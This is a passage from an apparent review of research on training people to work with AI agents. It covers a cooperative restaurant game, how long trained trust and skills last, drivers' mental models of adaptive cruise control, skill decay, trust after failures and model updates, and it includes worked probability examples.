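The researchers suggest several reasons for this. During practice, the waiters watched a replay after each of the chef's turns, and they may have learned to depend on these replays, which they didn't have in the final games. The customers and ingredients were random, so some games may have required little cooperation. The researchers also couldn't tell whether the waiters had stopped improving when practice ended, because the tips measured the pair's performance and not the waiter's.

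The groups were also small. The experiment had 52 volunteers, but the published statistics imply that the final comparison included only 33 waiters, or about eight per group. With groups of eight, a comparison between two groups has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 1.5 standard deviations, which would be a very large effect for 75 minutes of practice. The researchers also added the group without practice in a follow-on study, so its members may have differed from the others in ways that random assignment would have evened out.

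The waiters gave the two programs similar ratings for trust, reliance, adaptability and predictability, although the obedient one had helped them earn much more. They rated human chefs higher than either program on nearly everything. Chestnut Chang and colleagues think that people were judging how their partners behaved as well as how much they earned. But the groups were so small that the study could easily have missed a real difference between the programs' ratings.

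Anyone choosing an artificial practice partner should therefore look at more than its score. If teammates pick up each other's timing, as Johnson and colleagues believe, a partner that plays well but shares information late could teach trainees to do the same. The obedient chef nearly always accepts the waiter's recommendations, so it might give the waiter little practice working with someone who has reasons to refuse.

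For future experiments, Chestnut Chang and colleagues recommend checking trainees' proficiency before the final test and writing scenarios that force the players to rely on each other. In the restaurant game, several customers in a row could want potatoes when the kitchen has only enough for two. A waiter who understands the chef's position would recommend potatoes to the two best tippers and something else to the rest, while one who has learned only the waiter's role would recommend potatoes to everyone, leaving the chef with more orders than the kitchen can fill.

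## How long trained trust and teamwork last

Suppose a trainee finishes a course on the satellite system with a new habit of opening the review whenever an image is cloudy. Trainers can test in four ways how well the habit lasts. They can bring the trainee back after a month. They can let the system make a bad mistake and see whether the trainee starts overruling its correct verdicts too. They can present a new situation, such as smoke instead of cloud, or replace the system with an updated version.

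A trained habit that lasts after an agent is updated isn't always a good result. If the new version reads cloudy images well, a trainee who still opens every review, as the course taught, is wasting time.

The main training experiments covered these tests unevenly.

| Study | Planned break before the test | Agent made errors in the test | Failures or situations not in training | Different agent or partner |
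|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manzey and colleagues, spacecraft cabin | None | Yes | No | No |
| 2016 experiment, simulated plant | One week | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nkusi and colleagues, commuting drivers | None, but five drives over 9 to 13 days | Yes | Yes | No |
| Johnson and colleagues, drone teams | None | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mozannar and colleagues, traffic lights | None | Yes | No | No |
| Bowers and colleagues, surveillance game | None | No | No | No |
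| Chestnut Chang and colleagues, restaurant game | None | No | No | Yes |

Only the plant experiment had a real break between training and test, and none of the seven studies tested people on an updated version of the agent they had trained with. A delayed test also needs an immediate one, because the delayed test alone can't show whether a trainee forgot the lesson or never learned it.

The lack of delayed tests matters because a delay can reverse a result. In the meta-analysis by Wickens and colleagues, increasing difficulty improved performance on immediate tests but slightly harmed it on delayed ones. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 133 papers on people working with agents and found that most concerned roles and coordination, with very little on how teams improve over the long term. Longer experiments are possible, such as one in the doctoral dissertation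 *The dynamics of trust and reliance in human-AI interactions*, in which people planned deliveries in four sessions over two weeks while the AI's performance changed.

### Warnings that never come true

Some of the best evidence on delays comes from drivers. Adaptive cruise control holds a car at a set speed and slows it to keep a set distance from the vehicle ahead, but its sensors can't handle every situation. In *The evolution of mental model, trust and acceptance of adaptive cruise control*, Beggiato and Krems (2013) studied how drivers' first information about the system affected their later beliefs. Their 51 participants drove the same 56 km of simulated motorway three times within six weeks, always with the same system. One group of 17 read a correct description of it, another read an idealised description that left out its problems, and the third read about extra problems that never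 occurred.

Beggiato's doctoral thesis, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, reports that with experience, the other two groups came to understand the system much as the correctly informed drivers did. Trust rose steadily among the correctly informed drivers, even though the system failed for them too. The drivers given too many warnings started with less trust, but theirs also rose. Among the drivers given the idealised description, trust fell steadily and didn't recover.

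The drivers also did a visual task throughout, and Beggiato used their pace on it to measure alertness, since people who expect trouble should do less of the task. Correctly informed drivers slowed down on the task when they approached a situation the system might not handle. Drivers given the idealised description did so only after the system had failed once in that situation. Those who had read about invented problems were already less alert to them on the second drive.

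The warnings that never came true faded, which was harmless in this experiment because the problems didn't exist. But a driver can't distinguish an invented problem from a real one that hasn't happened yet, and real warnings faded in the same way on the road. In *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues had 15 people read the relevant parts of the owner's manual and then drive the same route ten times over two months. The drivers' trust and skill changed most at the start and levelled off after the fifth drive, at about 185 km or three and a half hours. Limitations they hadn't experienced tended to drop out of their understanding of the system.

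Ten uneventful drives are poor evidence against a rare problem. Suppose a driver is 90% sure of a warning that the car may not detect stopped vehicles, and that a real fault of this kind would show itself once in 50 drives. The chance of ten drives without seeing it is then 0.98^10, or about 0.82. If the warning is false, the chance is 1. By Bayes' rule, the driver should now be 88% sure:

0.9 × 0.82 / (0.9 × 0.82 + 0.1 × 1) ≈ 0.88

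Even after 100 uneventful drives, the figure would be 54%. A driver who no longer thinks about stopped vehicles after ten drives has forgotten the warning rather than learned that it was wrong.

Beggiato recommends periodic reminders, perhaps on the car's display, and concludes that more information is better in the long run. The reminders seem sensible, though most of the Berlin students missed the first silent fault even with a warning fresh in their minds. Control rooms can do better than drivers by staging the forgotten failure in a simulator every few months. Six weeks is probably too short to test the conclusion about more information, because people who have seen several warnings come to nothing may stop taking them seriously over a longer period.

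### Six months with a new car

Carney, Gaspar and colleagues (2022) followed ordinary owners for much longer in *An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences Affect Drivers' Mental Models*. The 39 recruits had bought their first car with adaptive cruise control within the previous six weeks, and the researchers gave them no training. Thirty-seven completed six months of questionnaires, with 8 questions about what the system does and 15 about its limitations.

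| Average score | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 4 | Week 8 | Week 16 | Week 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions correct | 68.6% | 69.9% | 73.7% | 73.2% | 70.6% | 74.9% |
| What the system does | 89.5% | 88.5% | 90.2% | 87.5% | 86.8% | 87.8% |
| Its limitations | 57.5% | 60.0% | 64.5% | 65.6% | 64.3% | 65.9% |
| Confidence | 70.6% | 72.6% | 79.4% | 80.2% | 82.5% | 84.1% |

Nearly all the gain in knowledge of limitations came in the first month, and the gain over the whole six months was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07), but confidence kept rising. By the end, 12 of the 37 drivers were in a group that got 67% of the questions right with an average confidence of 90%. Their daily driving had not corrected their mistakes, as one would expect if the situations they misunderstood seldom came up.

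Carney and colleagues also report that drivers with strong final scores had improved over the six months, while those with weak final scores had got worse. Some of this pattern comes from sorting drivers by their final scores, because anyone who had a lucky last test was more likely to land in a strong group and appear to have improved.

Afterwards, 27 of the owners drove in a simulator in which the cruise control failed to respond to a slow motorcycle, a work zone and a vehicle off-centre in the lane. The researchers compared them with two groups from an earlier study, one with hardly any training and one with a short but extensive introduction to the system. The owners' reactions generally fell between those of the two groups. They reacted to the off-centre vehicle as fast as the well-trained group did, but reacted more slowly than that group to the motorcycle (p = 0.02).

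A short course therefore seems to have taught people more than half a year of driving did. But the earlier study formed its groups by screening as well as training, so the well-trained drivers may have understood such systems better from the start. The comparison also can't show how long the course's effects last. To find out, researchers would need to train new owners when they buy the car and test them six months later alongside untrained owners.

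The situations drivers experience seem to matter more than how long they have driven. In the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Change in Mental Models of ADAS in Relation to Quantity and Quality of Exposure*, a group with enhanced exposure understood the driver-assistance system as well after one session as the regular group did after four. The foundation recommends introducing new users to a range of chosen situations, on the road or in training. This supports using event-based scenarios rather than free play in a simulator.

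### What skill-decay research suggests

There are no long follow-ups of people who work with agents, so the best guide is research on how people lose other skills. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 189 results from 53 articles. Skill had hardly changed immediately after training (a standardised difference of −0.01), but after more than a year without practice it was 1.4 standard deviations lower. If scores follow a bell curve, about 92% of newly trained people would outscore the average person after such a gap.

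In 1998, Arthur and colleagues found that people lose cognitive skills faster than physical ones, and accuracy faster than speed. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a later meta-analysis, also links greater mental demands to greater loss. Judging whether an agent's verdict is wrong is a mental task that depends on accuracy, so it is reasonable to infer that the skill fades fairly quickly, though neither analysis was about supervising autonomous agents. The 1998 figures are also limited because, according to *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), which draws on 457 reports of skills with a physical component, earlier reviews relied on a modest number of studies, mostly with short gaps between training and testing.

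Operators who work with an agent every day can still lose the skill of catching its errors, because daily work gives them practice only when the agent makes one. If an update cuts an agent's errors from one in 1,000 verdicts to one in 10,000, an operator who sees 100 verdicts a shift will meet an error only about every 100 shifts, or every 20 weeks at five shifts a week. Operators therefore need refresher scenarios more as the agent improves, because they go longer without practice.

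A team can lose a skill when a member leaves, even if no individual forgets it. The coordination that Johnson and colleagues taught in a single day depended on people knowing what their teammates needed. If each of two human members has a 20% chance of leaving within a year, the chance that the pair is still together after a year is 64%. A newcomer would need to learn how both the agent and the remaining teammate work, and that teammate would need to adjust somewhat to the newcomer.

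### After the agent fails

After a failure, an operator may become too wary or carry on as before. After feedback on four wrong answers in a row, only 21% of the students in one experiment by Jones and colleagues still followed the bad assistant, but the students in that experiment had been very confident of their own answers from the start. In another of the experiments, the bad assistant still persuaded 61% of students who were unsure of their answers. Repeated failure with feedback therefore mostly protected students who were already confident and needed the least help.

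Understanding an automated system may protect people better than trusting it less. *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control* (Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2015) compared drivers who used adaptive cruise control with drivers who didn't. It found that drivers' understanding of the system affected how they reacted when it failed, but found no effect of their trust in it. The study had only 26 participants, so it could have missed a modest effect of trust.

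In *Towards a Theory of Longitudinal Trust Calibration in Human–Robot Teams*, de Visser, Peeters and colleagues (2020) propose that failures also affect the relationship between operator and robot over a longer period. In their theory, an operator expects a robot to do a particular task at a certain level, and after each joint task adjusts that expectation toward the actual result. The two also have a running balance of goodwill, called relationship equity, which grows with good experiences and shrinks with bad ones. One failure changes little when the balance is high, but even a small failure can do damage when it is negative.

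They suggest measuring equity as the area under the curve of this balance over time, so the order of events matters. Suppose a success adds 1, a failure subtracts 3, and an operator experiences five successes and one failure. The balance ends at 2 in any order. If the failure comes first, the balance runs −3, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, which sums to −3. If it comes last, the balance runs 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 2, which sums to 17.

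By this measure, planting a failure early in a course would lower trust for a long time. The Berlin experiment with one early wrong diagnosis is somewhat reassuring, because trust recovered and the extra checking still lasted.

A robot could also try to manage its teammate's trust. Trust dampening means lowering expectations that are too high, for example by warning about a task the robot does badly. Trust repair means restoring trust after a failure, for example with an apology or an explanation. Whether a warning was wise depends on whether the failure it describes then happens. The cruise-control experiment by Beggiato and Krems covers three of the four combinations of warning or no warning with failure or no failure.

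| | A problem occurred | No problem occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers had a warning | Trust rose steadily | Trust started lower, then rose |
| Drivers had no warning | Trust fell and didn't recover | Not tested |

De Visser and colleagues argue that trust most needs repair after unexpected failures, and the drivers' results support this. They also suggest that needless warnings may reduce trust over time. This didn't happen to the drivers, but they had read their warnings only once, before the first drive. A robot that kept predicting failures and then succeeding might well become tiresome.

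Goodwill can also make trust less well calibrated. An operator who has had two good years with an agent may excuse its first few errors after a bad update, when those errors are the best evidence that something has changed. De Visser and colleagues expect well-calibrated trust to build goodwill, but goodwill doesn't necessarily keep trust calibrated. Their theory would be hard to test at present, because they deliberately left open how to measure trust and say that the model isn't ready for computer implementation. A test would also have to run for months. It would be hard for a hidden person to operate the robot for that long, so researchers would probably need a real autonomous teammate.

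### Carrying trust over to a new task

Agents built on language models can do many kinds of work, so operators often have to decide how far to trust one with a task they haven't seen it do. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) describes the risk that someone who has seen an AI do well will expect as much from it on a very different task, or that someone who has seen it fail will be too sceptical.

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) starts from the idea that rational users would reset their beliefs for each new task. That seems too strict, because an agent's success at one task can be useful evidence about how it will do at another. Suppose half of all agents are strong and succeed 90% of the time at any task, and the other half are weak and succeed 50% of the time. Before seeing an agent work, an operator should expect it to succeed 70% of the time. Five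 successes in a row at one task make it about 95% likely that the agent is strong, so the operator should put its chance of success at a new task at 88% rather than return to 70%.

If success at one task doesn't help predict success at the other, 70% is right. Real agents are somewhere in between, and the gap between 79% and 25% for two kinds of work at OpenAI suggests that operators should carry over fairly little trust from one kind of task to another. Trainers could check how much their own trainees carry over by asking them, before each new kind of task, how often they expect the agent to succeed, and then comparing the answers with the agent's record on both tasks.

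### When the agent is updated

An update that improves an agent can still make its team perform worse. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) calls an update compatible if it fits what users have already learned about the system. Suppose the old version of the satellite system, which is reliable on clear images and poor on cloudy ones, has to judge 200 clear images and 100 cloudy ones. A well-trained operator accepts its verdicts on the clear images and judges the cloudy ones by hand, getting 75% of those right.

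Two possible updates both raise the system's overall accuracy from 80% to 90%.

| | Old version | Update A | Update B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear images right (of 200) | 200 | 180 | 200 |
| Cloudy images right (of 100) | 40 | 90 | 70 |
| System's overall accuracy | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| Team score with the old habits (of 300) | 275 | 255 | 275 |
| Team score if the operator accepts everything (of 300) | 240 | 270 | 270 |

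With update A, the operator accepts 20 new errors on clear images and does unnecessary work on cloudy ones, so the team's score falls by 20 points. Retraining the operator to accept everything recovers 15 points, but the team still scores 5 points lower than with the old system, whose errors were easy to avoid because they all occurred on cloudy images. Update B is as accurate as A, and the operator's habits remain correct with it.

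Developers don't get compatible updates automatically. On three high-stakes classification tasks, Bansal and colleagues found that standard machine-learning methods failed to produce them. Their remedy is to penalise new errors during retraining. In simplified form, the software would minimise:

total errors + *λ* × new errors

New errors are those on cases the old version got right, and *λ* sets how much extra they count. Suppose both updates still classify correctly all 40 cloudy images that the old version had right. Each makes 30 errors in total, but A makes 20 new ones and B makes none. With *λ* at 0.5, A scores 40 and B scores 30, so B is better because lower scores are better. However, the penalty can favor a less accurate update. A third candidate with 25 errors, 20 of them new, would score 35 and rank below B.

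Most organisations can't retrain the commercial models behind their agents, but they can check for new errors themselves after an update. They could run the old and new versions on a set of past tasks and list those at which only the old version succeeds. Trainers could then put those situations into the next scenarios. However, *What Lies Beneath?* (2023), a study of people identifying historical figures with facial recognition, observes that the cost of thorough testing often leads to updates that users hardly hear about. It found that changes to the model affected how well people and the AI performed together, what users did afterwards and their theories about how the AI worked.

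After an update, a short list of what has become better and worse would help operators more than an announcement that "the model has been upgraded", which doesn't let them know whether the system now handles cloudy images differently. According to *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), earlier research found that users often keep trusting a system after an update has made it worse, and that simply hearing about an update can help restore trust after failures. Pareek et al. (2024) studied such an announcement as a way to repair trust, alongside apologies, denials and promises. Restoring trust is useful only if the update has fixed the problem.

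Operators may also misjudge an updated agent because of how it explains itself. Wang and Yin (2023), in *Watch Out for Updates*, tested in randomised experiments whether people's trust and satisfaction depend on how similar an AI's explanations are before and after an update. *Assessing Policy Updates* reports that changes in explanations affect how accurate and consistent people think the AI is. Operators could therefore think an agent is new when it makes the same errors but explains itself differently, or miss new errors because its explanations have stayed the same.

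How often operators need retraining depends partly on how fast their agents change. Between March and October 2026, the success rate of OpenAI's agents on tasks of two to four hours doubled, rising by about 3.3 percentage points a month. At that pace, a success rate printed in a training manual would be five percentage points too low after about six weeks.

Operators don't always need a new course when an agent's failure rate changes. In the earlier example, checking saved time if the agent failed more than once in 60 tasks. If an update lowers the failure rate from 10% to 5%, operators should still check, and a note in the manual would be enough. If the rate falls from 2% to 1%, they should stop checking everything, and they may need practice to break the habit.

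The satellite operator, for example, might never discover update A's new errors, because the old training was to accept clear images without checking them. Occasional random checks would reveal the errors. If the system is now wrong on one clear image in ten, 29 checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one error (1 − 0.9^29 ≈ 0.953). An operator who checks one clear image in 20 would go through about 580 clear images to complete 29 checks, so it makes sense to check far more often in the first days after an update and then cut back.
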